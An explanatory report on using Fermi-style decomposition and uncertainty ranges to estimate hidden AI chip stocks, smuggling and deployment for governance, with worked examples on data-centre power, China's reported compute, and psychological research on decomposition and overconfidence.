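# Fermi-style estimation of hidden AI compute and deployment for governance

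## What is hidden about AI compute and deployment, and what a Fermi estimate is

Fermi estimation is a way to work out a number that nobody has measured or published. The estimator breaks the number into several quantities that can each be estimated at least roughly from evidence, states the assumption behind each one, and then multiplies, divides or adds them. The result should be right to about a factor of ten or better. The method is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, and physics teachers have long drilled students in it with questions such as how many piano tuners work in Chicago.

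Governments and researchers now apply Fermi estimation to artificial intelligence because many of the numbers that matter for policy are not public. Nobody publishes full figures on how many AI chips exist, who uses them, how many have been smuggled across borders, how many models are in service, or how many copies of those models run at once. Most of these are questions about compute, the field's shorthand for computing capacity.

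### The basic terms

An AI chip is a processor that does many simple calculations in parallel, which is what neural networks require. Nvidia, the largest seller, calls its chips GPUs. Google has its own design, the TPU, and Amazon has Trainium. Engineers mount the chips in servers, often eight to a server. A data centre is the building that supplies the servers with power, cooling and network connections.

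Developers use these chips for training and inference. Training produces a model by adjusting its internal numbers (the weights) over a huge body of data. Inference means running the trained model to serve users or do work. A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word, so tokens are the usual measure of inference volume. A running copy is one instance of a model working on one stream of tasks at a given moment, and a single model may have a great many copies running at once.

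A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training runs are measured in total FLOP, and chip speeds in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Nvidia's H100, the flagship AI chip of 2023 and much of 2024, has a peak speed of 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the methodology for a dataset from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts convert chip counts to H100-equivalents (H100e). They divide a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiply by the number of chips. For example, Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as the H100 on this measure, so a million TPUv7s equal about 2.3 million H100e (Epoch AI, *AI Chip Users*, 2026).

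Chips doing real work run below their theoretical peak speed. Utilisation is the share of capacity in use, but people use the word for both single chips and whole fleets. An H100 that does 800 trillion operations a second is running at about 40% of its peak. A fleet with 40% of its chips idle has a utilisation of 60%, however fast the other chips run.

Estimators usually state their uncertainty as a 90% interval, a range that they believe has a 90% chance of containing the true value. Epoch AI's central estimate of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI calculates the interval with a computer model that repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random. It concedes that some of the inputs involve guesswork, so the interval is a careful statement of belief and weaker than a measured margin of error.

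### What companies disclose, and what they do not

Money is the best-documented part. As a listed company, Nvidia reports its revenue every quarter. Its data-centre business took in $89.0 billion in the quarter to 26 July 2026, according to Nvidia (2026), and $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) splits the October figure into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers, the companies with the largest cloud data centres, and $47.5 billion from smaller AI clouds, industry and other enterprises. The new Vera Rubin platform brought in nearly $20 billion. To convert revenue into a number of chips, an estimator needs the mix of products and the price of each, and Nvidia seems to have published no list price for a flagship AI product since 2020.

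Public counts of AI chips by type are incomplete. Nvidia does not consistently break down its sales by chip, as Epoch AI notes in the methodology for its sales data. The best figures come from a remark by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, which implies that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and its close relatives) and 3 million of the later Blackwell chips through October 2025, excluding China. Huang said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each chip package separately. Amazon has disclosed that it had deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips by early 2026. Google gives no TPU volumes, and the available counts for Huawei, the Chinese chipmaker, come from outside analysts.

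These gaps probably exist because listed companies have to report revenue but not units, and publishing both would let rivals and customers work out the average price. Google has also mostly kept its TPUs and rented out time on them instead of selling them. Epoch AI (2026) attributes the TPUs to Google in its estimate of who owns which chips.

OpenAI is the only leading developer to have directly disclosed its computing capacity over time, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI gave its capacity as electrical power, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW by the end of 2025. The figure for Anthropic, 1.4 GW at the end of 2025, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors. As a competitor, OpenAI has an interest in the comparison, and Epoch AI allows for a larger error in this figure.

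These numbers are hard to find because of corporate structure as well as commercial secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their chips, so the hardware belongs to the cloud companies. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs sit inside parent companies that also run AI chips for other purposes, such as advertising. Outsiders have to guess at the split, so Epoch AI's 90% interval for DeepMind, about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100e, is clearly wider than its interval for OpenAI. Technical reports on individual models do not supply the missing numbers either. *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, a survey by the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, found no information about the hardware behind at least 40% of top models.

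Compute and deployment are even harder to estimate for models that a company uses only internally. These models have no price list, public interface or outside customers, so outsiders have nothing to count, and the compute they use is hidden within the company's total for research and development.

Large developers also don't publish how many copies of a model are running. The number changes from minute to minute with demand, and publishing it would give competitors a good idea of a company's sales and costs. If anyone can download a model's weights, no single party could count the copies. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that monitoring inference requires knowing about all of it, and that small models already run on personal laptops.

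Buyers and sellers of smuggled chips hide their trade deliberately, because disclosing it would mean confessing to an offence. A chip that a reseller diverts to China can appear in Nvidia's accounts as an ordinary sale to a buyer elsewhere. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast assumes no data-centre compute revenue from China.

### Fermi's scraps of paper

The classic Fermi estimate dates from 16 July 1945, when Fermi watched the first nuclear test, Trinity, from ten miles away. His memorandum, *My Observations During the Explosion at Trinity on July 16, 1945*, records that the blast of air reached him about 40 seconds after the explosion. He dropped small pieces of paper from about six feet before, during and after the blast passed, and saw them shift by about 2½ metres. From this he estimated that the explosion was equivalent to 10 kilotons of TNT. The modern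 figure is 25 kilotons, give or take 2, so the estimate he made within minutes and with almost no equipment was about 40% of the true value.

Fermi never explained his calculation. Katz (2021), in *Fermi at Trinity*, reconstructed how it might have gone:

- The part of the blast wave that pushed air outwards was about 500 metres thick and travelled at the speed of sound, 340 metres a second. A shift of 2.5 metres then implies a peak air speed of 2 × 2.5 × 340 ÷ 500, or 3.4 metres a second.
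- Air moving at that speed, in a half-shell of that thickness ten miles out, means that the blast wave was carrying about 1.5 kilotons of energy.
- Only part of a bomb's energy is still in the blast wave at such a distance. A formula familiar at Los Alamos, where the bomb was designed, puts the share at about 0.15, and 1.5 ÷ 0.15 gives 10 kilotons.

Fermi could observe the paper, but he had to take the share from theory, and his result depended on it. A numerical calculation from the same decade implied a share of only 0.016, which would have given Fermi a yield of around 90 kilotons, a figure Katz calls impossible. Katz also notes that 10 kilotons was a lower bound, because it left out energy that the bomb had given off as radiation. The estimate was still good enough to declare the test a success, which did not require knowing the yield to within a few kilotons.

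### A building with 10 megawatts

Suppose that an analyst learns of a building with a power supply of 10 megawatts (MW) and wants to know how many H100s it could hold. The estimate has two factors:

number of chips = power supply ÷ power per chip

Ten megawatts (MW) is 10,000 kilowatts (kW). As a first guess, an H100 with its share of the server and the cooling uses 1.0 to 1.4 kW. Dividing 10,000 by those figures gives roughly 7,000 to 10,000 chips in the building. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 5,000 H100s need about 6 MW, or 1.2 kW each, which would mean about 8,300 chips, within that range.

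However, the guess for power per chip looks too low once cooling is included. Epoch AI uses 1.275 kW per H100 for the server alone and about 1.45 kW with other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. Engineers express them as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of the whole building's power to the power of its computing equipment, and Epoch AI allows for values from 1.1 to 1.7.

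| What the 10 MW has to cover | Power per H100 | H100s in the building |
|---|---|---|
| Servers only | 1.275 kW | about 7,800 |
| Servers and other computing equipment | 1.45 kW | about 6,900 |
| The same plus cooling and losses, PUE of 1.1 | 1.6 kW | about 6,300 |
| The same plus cooling and losses, PUE of 1.7 | 2.5 kW | about 4,000 |

The first estimate of 7,000 to 10,000 chips is therefore reasonable if the 10 MW is the power that reaches the computing equipment. If it is the supply to the whole building, 4,000 to 6,300 is better. Either estimate is enough to distinguish a site with thousands of chips from one with hundreds or a hundred thousand. But the difference may affect whether we conclude that the building could house a cluster of 5,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could hide clusters of that size and link them for one large training run. OpenAI's disclosed gigawatts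 are ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI gives a 90% chance that they refer to the computing equipment and a 10% chance that they refer to whole facilities.

The calculation also assumes that the chips are H100s. In Nvidia's later GB200 systems, each chip takes about 2.09 kW with its surrounding equipment and counts as 2.53 H100e. Ten megawatts would then power about 4,800 chips, equivalent to 12,100 H100e, compared with 6,900 if the chips were H100s. The building may also contain no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that around 500 data centres worldwide are above 10 MW and that more than 80% of data-centre power goes to work other than AI. Both estimates are a few years old and the AI share has surely grown, but a building's power supply alone still gives only an upper limit on the AI compute inside.

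### The decisions that use such numbers

Officials who set export controls need to know how much compute a permitted sale would add to a rival's stock. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a think-tank analysis, addresses this kind of question for possible sales of Nvidia's B30A chip. Some laws, including the EU's AI Act, attach duties to a model once its training compute passes a set number of FLOP, and a regulator without a full declaration from the developer has to estimate that compute. Verifying an international agreement to limit training would mean, as Scher and Thiergart describe it, showing that a country's chips do not have enough unexplained hours left for a forbidden run, so inspectors must first know how many chips there are. Planners of power and labour need to know how much electricity AI will use and how much work its running copies could do. The chips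 in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, more than 15 million H100e in total, would draw over 10 GW before counting servers and cooling, about twice New York City's average consumption.

All of these estimates follow much the same steps. The estimator first defines the quantity, since a vague definition can shift the answer as much as a bad guess (the 10 MW building is a mild case). The estimator then chooses the factors, gives each a range, multiplies the ranges, and checks for factors that tend to be wrong together or that have no firm bounds. After that, the estimator compares the result with an independently derived figure. The applications begin with the world's stock of chips and its users, followed by smuggled chips, China's compute and undeclared data centres. Models in service and running copies come later because their number depends on the compute available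 to run them. Whether an estimate is good enough to act on can only be judged at the end, with a particular decision in view.

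## Defining the quantity and choosing the factors

An estimate begins with a decision about what to count. "China's AI compute" might mean the chips Chinese companies own, the chips inside China's borders, or the chips Chinese developers use, wherever they are. An analyst could express any of these in chips or in H100e, and as a total at one date or an amount added over a year. Two analysts who choose differently can publish figures that differ severalfold, even if neither has made a mistake.

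### Stock and flow, owned and used

A stock is an amount at one moment, and a flow is an amount added over a period. The Chinese government reports the country's AI computing capacity as a stock, which was 2,185 exaflops at the end of June 2026, up 177% in a year, according to Xinhua (2026). (An exaflop in this usage is a billion billion operations a second.) The stock a year earlier must have been about 790 exaflops, and the net flow over the year about 1,400. Quoting the flow as China's total would understate it by more than a third. The date matters too, because the official figure for the end of March was 1,882 exaflops, so the stock grew by 16% in one quarter.

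Chip sales are a flow, and analysts add them up to get a stock. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips that are delivered and ready to install, although some may not run for a while, and does not subtract retired chips. Epoch reasons that recent chips make up most of the total, so old ones matter little. That is fair while sales grow quickly, but the error would increase if sales levelled off.

Confusing the installed stock with the compute in use is a more serious error. The demand-side half of *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part analysis in the Chinese technology and policy newsletter ChinaTalk, goes from a minimum of 558,000 H100e in use to an installed stock of 2.8 million by assuming that only 20% of the whole fleet is in use.

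When companies rent chips, the chips may be owned in one country, located in another and used by a company from a third. ByteDance, the parent company of TikTok, rents a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, from the American cloud company Oracle. An analyst who sorts chips by owner might list these under the United States, even though a Chinese company uses them. Epoch AI limits its smuggling estimate to chips physically moved into China, and excludes foreign cloud compute that Chinese customers rent, which US export rules generally permit. The newsletter ChinaTalk includes rented compute, which makes up more than a third of its total for China. An official who wants to know whether border enforcement works needs a count of the chips inside China, while one who wants to know what Chinese developers could train needs to include the rented chips too. Adding a Chinese total based on use to an American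 total based on ownership may count the chips in Johor twice.

Counts of text need the same care. A language model can read a whole prompt in parallel but has to write its answer one token at a time, so writing a token usually takes much more of a chip's time than reading one. Suppose a model reads a 10,000-token document and writes a 500-token summary. A company that reports all tokens processed would count 10,500, which is 21 times the 500 it would count if it reported only tokens written. An analyst who divided the larger count by the speed at which one copy writes could overestimate the number of running copies by nearly as much.

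### The H20 and the limits of H100e

H100e corrects only for differences in chips' arithmetic speed. Epoch AI uses each chip's "dense" 8-bit speed. Chip makers often also advertise a "sparse" speed, typically twice as high, which a chip reaches only when it can skip zeros in the calculation. An analyst who uses the sparse speed by mistake will typically be off by a factor of two. Even with the right speed, Epoch AI describes H100e as an imperfect proxy because it depends on specifications on paper.

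The H20 is the best example of the problem. After the United States tightened its limits on arithmetic performance in October 2023, Nvidia responded with this chip for the Chinese market. It had about 15% of the arithmetic power of Nvidia's H200 but unusually high memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its own memory. ChinaTalk, working from Epoch AI's data, estimates that China bought about 1.5 million H20s before sales stopped in April 2025, which come to about 224,000 H100e. On ChinaTalk's figures, the H20 accounts for about 76% of the foreign AI chips that China has bought legally since 2020, but only 48% of their H100e.

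H100e probably understates the H20's capacity for inference. To write each token, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory, and its arithmetic units often wait for the data. ChinaTalk therefore considers the H20 arguably more powerful than the H100 for serving a model to users. Even if the two chips were only equal at this task, China's H20s would do the inference work of 1.5 million H100s, which is 6.7 times their H100e count of 224,000. The H100e count is the better estimate for large training runs, where arithmetic is more often the bottleneck.

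The right figure depends on the question. Someone estimating how many copies of a model China could run should convert H20s by how fast they serve tokens, while someone estimating the largest possible training run can use H100e. A single national total in H100e does not show this difference, and it is most misleading for a country that holds many chips like the H20.

### China's "dark compute"

In April 2026, a headline compared two figures for China's compute that were defined differently. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), reprinted from the South China Morning Post, reported that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than its public reports suggest. Zhang Yunming, a vice-minister of industry and information technology, announced the larger figure, 1,882 exaflops, at a government press conference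 on 21 April, according to Xinhua Daily Telegraph's *China’s Intelligent Computing Power Capacity Reaches 1,882 EFLOPS* (2026). The smaller figure came from the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers. Dividing 1,882 by 6,000 implies that China's listed machines totaled only about 0.31 exaflops.

The article itself warned that the two figures are not directly comparable. We can go further and split the 6,000 into factors.

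Some of the gap arises because the two figures count different operations. The Top500 ranks machines on a test called Linpack, which involves solving a huge set of equations with 64-bit numbers. The Chinese figure is for 16-bit numbers (China News Service, 2026), which chips can handle much faster because they are less precise. The English report in Xinhua Daily Telegraph gives the 1,882 exaflops without the number format, so its readers could not spot the difference. According to The Star, the figure falls to between 120 and 230 exaflops on the Top500's standard, so the number format explains a factor of 8 to 16.

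Actual machines show a similar gain from mixed number formats, but its size varies by machine. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* reports that El Capitan, an American machine with AI-style accelerators, scores 9.2 times higher on a test with mixed number formats than on a 64-bit test. LineShine, a Chinese machine built only from ordinary processors, scores 3.6 times higher.

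LineShine also shows how incomplete the list was. Jack Dongarra, a co-founder of the Top500, said Chinese institutions had stopped submitting their most advanced machines as tensions with the United States grew. LineShine then appeared in the June 2026 edition at 2.198 exaflops, according to The Stack's *China's CPU-only supercomputer tops power list*. If China's other entries stayed the same, LineShine raised the country's listed total about eightfold, to 2.5 exaflops. Had it been on the list in April, that month's headline would have said 750 times.

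That leaves a factor of roughly 50 to 90. Some of this gap may come from supercomputers that China still keeps off the list, but most of it probably comes from ordinary AI data centres. A cloud company has little reason to take thousands of chips away from paying customers to run Linpack. The ministry's figure is also likely to be a sum of rated speeds, whereas the Top500 records speeds achieved in a test.

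The same comparison would also produce dark compute in the United States, where nobody takes it as evidence of a secret programme. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a blog post based on Epoch AI data, puts the holdings of the main US cloud companies at around 16 million H100e. An H100 is about half as fast at 16-bit arithmetic as at 8-bit, so these chips amount to about 16,000 exaflops on the Chinese ministry's measure. El Capitan, the fastest American machine, has about 1.8 exaflops. Even if the list held ten El Capitans, the unlisted total would be nearly 900 times as large.

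At 16-bit speed, the ministry's figure of 1,882 exaflops is about 1.9 million H100e, close to the roughly 1.8 million that ChinaTalk counts inside China. If the exaflops were 8-bit, the result would be half as large. No outsider has audited the official figure, and it may include idle chips or generous performance ratings, but it does not support the idea of a hidden stock thousands of times larger than analysts thought.

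### Choosing the factors

With the quantity defined, the estimator has to choose factors. A good set meets four conditions:

- Each factor has its own evidence. If the estimator has to guess a factor from the answer that seems plausible, the factor adds nothing.
- There are few factors, because every extra one brings its own error.
- The factors do not overlap, so nothing counts twice.
- The factors leave no gap, so nothing of importance goes uncounted.

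One way to estimate the AI compute inside China starts from an official statistic. China News Service reports that the country's data centres had 14.45 million standard racks in use at the end of March 2026. An analyst could multiply this number by the share of racks that hold AI chips, the number of chips per rack and the H100e per chip. These factors neither overlap nor leave a gap, but only the number of racks has evidence behind it. The analyst might guess that 2 to 20% of racks hold AI chips, that each of those racks holds 8 to 32 chips, and that each chip provides between 0.15 H100e (an H20) and 2.5 H100e (a recent Nvidia chip). The low values multiply to about 350,000 H100e and the high values to 230 million, more than ten times all the AI compute that the leading chip designers have sold worldwide since 2022. Multiplying the extremes together is a crude way to combine ranges, but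 a better method would not make up for the missing evidence. A "standard rack" may also be a statistical unit of power rather than a physical cabinet, in which case chips per cabinet would be the wrong factor.

The other way is to add up chips by origin, as ChinaTalk does:

compute in China = legal imports + smuggled imports + domestic production

Every chip belongs to exactly one group, and the evidence differs by group. Company filings cover the legal imports, press reports and criminal cases give some idea of the smuggling, and the Chinese chip makers publish their own reports. ChinaTalk leaves out a few minor Chinese makers because their chips have no public specifications, and it does not subtract burned-out chips. Neither omission is likely to change the total much.

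A further advantage is that the uncertainty in each part of the estimate stays separate. The top of ChinaTalk's 90% interval is only 1.4 times the bottom for legal imports but 7 times the bottom for smuggled chips, so a researcher can see that the smuggling estimate needs more work. The calculation with racks multiplies three guesses together, so an error in any of them distorts the whole result.

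Careful arithmetic cannot make up for missing evidence. The blog post on cloud rentals starts from a fairly well-known total and allows for what American AI labs rent. It can only place Chinese use of US clouds between 670,000 and 9 million H100e, because the cloud companies do not publish the one factor that would settle the matter. The post sensibly concludes that the amount is unknown.

### Does breaking up a question improve the answer?

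Psychologists have tested this with questions whose answers they could look up. The results are more mixed than the popularity of the method suggests.

Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975), in *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, gave 151 business students at the Wharton School up to five questions. Half of each class answered directly. The other half estimated parts that the researchers had chosen, such as the share of families with a camera and the amount of film each owner used. The researchers compared each answer with the true value and divided the larger number by the smaller, so an answer of twice or half the true value has an error factor of 2.

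Estimating the parts worked better than estimating the answer directly in 11 of 13 comparisons, and about equally well in the other two. The advantage was statistically significant in nine. Decomposition helped most with the hardest questions. When students estimated how many pounds of tobacco the United States produced in 1969, 64% of those who answered directly were wrong by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of those who estimated the parts. Decomposition made almost no difference for the number of American families, which people knew fairly well.

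The students did worst at estimating how many postcards Philadelphia's high schools had sent to a radio contest. Their direct answers were typically off by a factor in the hundreds. The true number was 66.5 million, but the original article misprinted it as 66.5 billion. Other researchers cited the misprint without question, which suggests that researchers' intuitions for large numbers are not much better than their students'.

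*Structuring knowledge retrieval* (MacGregor, Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1988) compared five groups that received different amounts of help. The most structured aid gave people the parts and the way to combine them. Other groups only listed relevant factors, with or without estimating them, and one group had no aid. Accuracy and agreement between people generally improved with more structure. But the experimenters supplied that structure, and the paper acknowledges that an estimator in real life has to invent it. Armstrong and colleagues had earlier compared 11 students who built their own decompositions with 11 who received one. The self-made versions were worse on both questions, though with such small groups the difference could be chance.

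MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, then asked when the method works. They first reanalyzed the 1988 data. For six questions with large answers on which people disagreed widely, decomposition cut the typical error factor from 99 to 3. For five questions with smaller and more familiar answers, it raised the factor from 1.8 to 2.3. Next, they ran a new experiment in which 280 people in Oregon made 1,078 estimates across ten questions.

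| Question | True answer | Typical error factor, direct | Typical error factor, decomposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US car accidents a year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| World wheat harvest, in bushels | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |
| Area of the US, in square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
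| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
| Bank failures | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US a year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin, in inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of US presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |

For the six large quantities in MacGregor and Armstrong's study, the error factor fell by a median factor of about four. The paper reports "approximately a 20-fold improvement in accuracy", which is an overstatement because it comes from subtracting the error factors (a median difference of 19.8) instead of dividing them. The gain is still worthwhile, but it depends heavily on the question. Estimates improved on five of the six questions, and only three of those improvements were statistically significant.

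Decomposition failed on the question about Argentine immigrants because people's estimates of the parts varied as widely as their estimates of the whole, so splitting the question gave them more things to get wrong. Their errors also tended to reinforce one another. One of the parts was the population of the United States, and the median guess was wrong by a factor of almost two. Anyone making a serious estimate would look that number up. *Creating Algorithms as an Aid to Judgment* (Lichtenstein, MacGregor and Slovic, 1989) similarly concludes that people can learn to construct useful decompositions, but that a wrong fact in one of the parts can seriously bias the result.

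*Divide and conquer?* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) reports the evidence that most challenges the method. The study asked people for five points on a probability distribution for each quantity, where earlier studies had asked for one best guess. Some people judged the quantity directly, some used parts chosen by the experimenters, and some chose their own. Whoever chose the parts, decomposition made no significant difference to the accuracy of the central estimates or to how well the ranges matched reality. However, direct estimates tended to be too low, while decomposed estimates tended to be too high. According to MacGregor and Armstrong, participants reported that the parts were easier to estimate than the whole, and the experimenters had even given them the US population, so people evidently don't always know the parts better when they find them easier to estimate.

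Other work does not settle the disagreement. *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* reports better results from decomposition in two experiments on 32 general-knowledge questions, and attributes them partly to random errors cancelling out. However, those questions asked for probabilities rather than quantities. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition*, an effective altruism forum post, quotes a 2006 review of forecasting research that found surprisingly few controlled tests. The review said many proposals for decomposition rested on an act of faith, or on the fact that the method leaves an audit trail.

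The audit trail is a good reason to break the estimate into factors, at least for governance. If an agency says only that China has about 2 million H100e, a critic can do little except disagree, but publishing the factors would let the critic replace the one for smuggling and see how much the total changes.

Hidden compute also resembles the questions on which decomposition did well. The totals run into the millions, people's direct guesses vary enormously, and some of the factors are in company accounts. However, the participants in these experiments were mostly students and other members of the public answering from memory. Nobody can run the same test on smuggled chips, because no reference source gives the true number. Henrion and colleagues' study found a tendency to overestimate, which is a good reason to check any estimate built from parts against one made another way.

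MacGregor and Armstrong suggest comparing the range for the whole with the ranges for the parts, and estimating the whole directly if its range is narrower. Amazon has given its own count of Trainium2 chips, so dividing its spending by a guessed price per chip would take more work and give a worse answer.

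## Giving each factor a range and multiplying the ranges

Multiplying a single best guess for each factor gives an estimate but doesn't show how wrong it might be. The estimator therefore gives each factor a 90% interval and combines the intervals into a range for the result. Governments already do this for greenhouse gases. They can't measure every source of emissions, so for a national inventory they multiply the amount of an activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by the emissions per tonne, and report the uncertainty of the product. Much of the practical advice on ranges comes from that field.

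### From evidence to an interval

The evidence for a range can be messy, as it is for the price of Nvidia's GB200, one of the inputs to Epoch AI's count of Nvidia chips. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis puts a rack of 72 chips at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while the bank HSBC puts it at $2.6 million, or $36,000 per chip. Nvidia's computing revenue per chip must be lower than the rack price suggests, because part of that price pays for networking equipment, which Nvidia reports separately, and other companies supply some of the remaining parts. Epoch AI arrived at $35,000 to $40,000, decided that this was narrow enough to be a 50% interval, and widened it to $33,000 to $42,000, a step it calls "somewhat unprincipled".

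If the uncertainty is lognormal, a 90% interval is 2.44 times as wide as a 50% interval on a logarithmic scale. Widening the 50% interval by that factor would give about $32,000 to $44,000, so Epoch AI's range is a little too narrow by its own reasoning, though not by enough to matter much.

Where nobody has published a figure, the estimator has to rely on an expert's judgement. Frey, Penman and colleagues (2006), in *Uncertainties*, a chapter of the guidelines that the UN's climate panel writes for national inventories, describe how to get a range out of an expert. For a 90% interval, their method goes roughly as follows:

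1. Go through the evidence with the expert, including similar cases and any physical limits, such as a building's power supply.
2. Ask for a value so high that the truth has only a 1 in 20 chance of being higher, and ask what circumstances would make it that high.
3. Do the same for the low end, and then ask for the middle value.
4. Suggest a value outside the range and see how the expert reacts. If the expert can easily explain how it might come about, the range is too narrow.

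Asking for the ends of the range first probably helps, because people who start from a best guess tend to stay close to it. If experts disagree, Frey and colleagues advise against pushing them towards a consensus, since the disagreement is evidence of how little anyone knows.

### Why the range is usually a multiple

An estimate of "100,000 chips, to within a factor of three" means about 33,000 to 300,000. Frey and colleagues recommend ranges of this kind for positive quantities with large uncertainties. By contrast, "100,000 chips, give or take 150,000" would include negative numbers of chips, which are impossible. On a logarithmic scale, 33,000 and 300,000 are equally far from 100,000, so the estimator treats being three times too low as about as likely as being three times too high.

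The middle of such a range is the square root of the product of its ends. The middle of 10,000 to 1 million is 100,000, whereas the ordinary average is 505,000. The multiple, *k*, is the square root of the ratio of the top to the bottom. Epoch AI's price range for the GB200 has a *k* of 1.13.

Shares that could be close to 100% need a distribution that stops there. If an analyst thinks that 60% of a fleet is busy, to within a factor of two, the top of the range is an impossible 120%. For narrow ranges, the choice of distribution hardly matters. When Epoch AI switched its price ranges for AMD's chips and Google's TPUs to lognormal distributions in January 2026, its medians and intervals barely changed.

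### Most 90% intervals are too narrow

In experiments, people's 90% intervals usually contain the truth only 40 to 60% of the time. *The case for overconfidence is overstated* questions whether this is irrational, arguing that people trade accuracy against usefulness. An interval of 1 million to 1 billion for the population of the UK is certain to be right but tells the listener almost nothing, so people risk a narrower one. Honest intervals are also hard to reward, because if experimenters pay people for having exactly nine out of ten intervals contain the truth, a participant can earn the payment by giving nine intervals from zero to infinity and one absurd interval. This may well excuse the participants, but an official who reads "90%" as nine chances in ten is still misled.

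People get somewhat better at giving ranges with practice. *Enriching students' conceptual understanding of confidence intervals* (2017) describes a classroom exercise in which 14 students repeatedly gave 90% intervals for trivia questions. Their scores improved over five rounds, but they were still overconfident at the end of the semester.

Language models have the same problem. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested small models on Fermi questions from a school science competition, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. GPT-4o-mini's 90% intervals contained the right answer 63% of the time, and its 99% intervals only 64% of the time. Newer and larger models may do better.

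Epstein and colleagues also found a way to correct the models' intervals. They took questions with known answers, measured how far the true answers fell outside the intervals, and widened later intervals by enough to cover most of those misses. The widened intervals then contained the true answer almost exactly as often as intended. But this works only if the new questions resemble the old ones, which rules it out for hidden quantities such as smuggling totals.

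Intervals calculated from data can be too narrow as well. *Are our 95% CIs only worth 45% confidence?*, a preprint, discusses a review of 512 meta-analyses in ecology and evolution in which only 45% of the individual studies' 95% intervals contained the overall average. Part of the reason may be that the studies looked at different species and places, so their true values differed. An estimator who uses a factor from one setting in another has the same problem.

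Estimates of AI chips can occasionally be checked against disclosed figures too. Epoch AI inferred from Amazon's data centres that there were about 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, then cut this to 1.4 million after Amazon published its own count, so the first estimate was too high by a factor of 1.8. Its model of Nvidia's sales gave 2.54 million Blackwell chips through October 2025, while Nvidia's own figure was 3 million. The estimate was too low by a factor of 1.18, which is more than the factor of 1.13 that the GB200 price range allows. Epoch AI suggests it may have assigned too little revenue to Blackwell or overestimated the average price.

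Later, Epoch AI fixed an error in its Nvidia code and found that the corrected count of H100s and H200s was higher than Nvidia's. It then raised its price assumptions slightly, which brought the count back down. This was a reasonable use of the evidence, but Nvidia's count is now partly an input to the model, so it is no longer a fully independent test.

### The rule for independent factors

Suppose that each factor is lognormal and that the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one factor is no guide to the mistakes in the others. If factor *i* is known to within a multiple *k<sub>i</sub>* either way, the product is known to within a multiple *K*, where

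(ln *K*)² = (ln *k*₁)² + (ln *k*₂)² + (ln *k*₃)² + …

The rule works because logarithms turn multiplication into addition, and the variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances. (The variance is the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.) Dividing by a factor adds as much uncertainty as multiplying by it.

Four factors might be known to within multiples of 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 3. The squared natural logarithms of these multiples add up to 1.885. The square root of that sum is 1.373, and *e* to that power is 3.95, so the 90% interval for the product runs from about a quarter of the central estimate to about four times it.

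| Factor known to within | (ln *k*)² | Share of the variance | *K* if this factor became exactly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.033 | 2% | 3.9 |
| 1.5 | 0.164 | 9% | 3.7 |
| 2 | 0.480 | 25% | 3.3 |
| 3 | 1.207 | 64% | 2.3 |

Multiplying the extremes gives 1.2 × 1.5 × 2 × 3, or about 11. The resulting range is much too wide for a 90% interval, because this method assumes that all four factors are at the same end of their ranges at once. If the factors are independent, their product has a more than 99% chance of falling inside that range.

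Simple greenhouse gas inventories use a similar formula with percentages. The GHG Management Institute warns that this formula assumes every input has a normal distribution. Our four factors could be 20%, 50%, 100% and 200% too low. The squares of these percentages add up to 52,900, and the square root is 230%, so a central estimate of 100,000 chips would have a lower limit of minus 130,000.

The rule also narrows the earlier estimate of China's AI compute from its data-centre racks, which ranged from 350,000 to 230 million H100e. The three guessed factors have multiples of about 3.2, 2 and 4.1, which combine to a *K* of 7. With a central estimate of 9 million, the interval becomes roughly 1.3 million to 63 million, which is still too wide to be useful for setting export policy.

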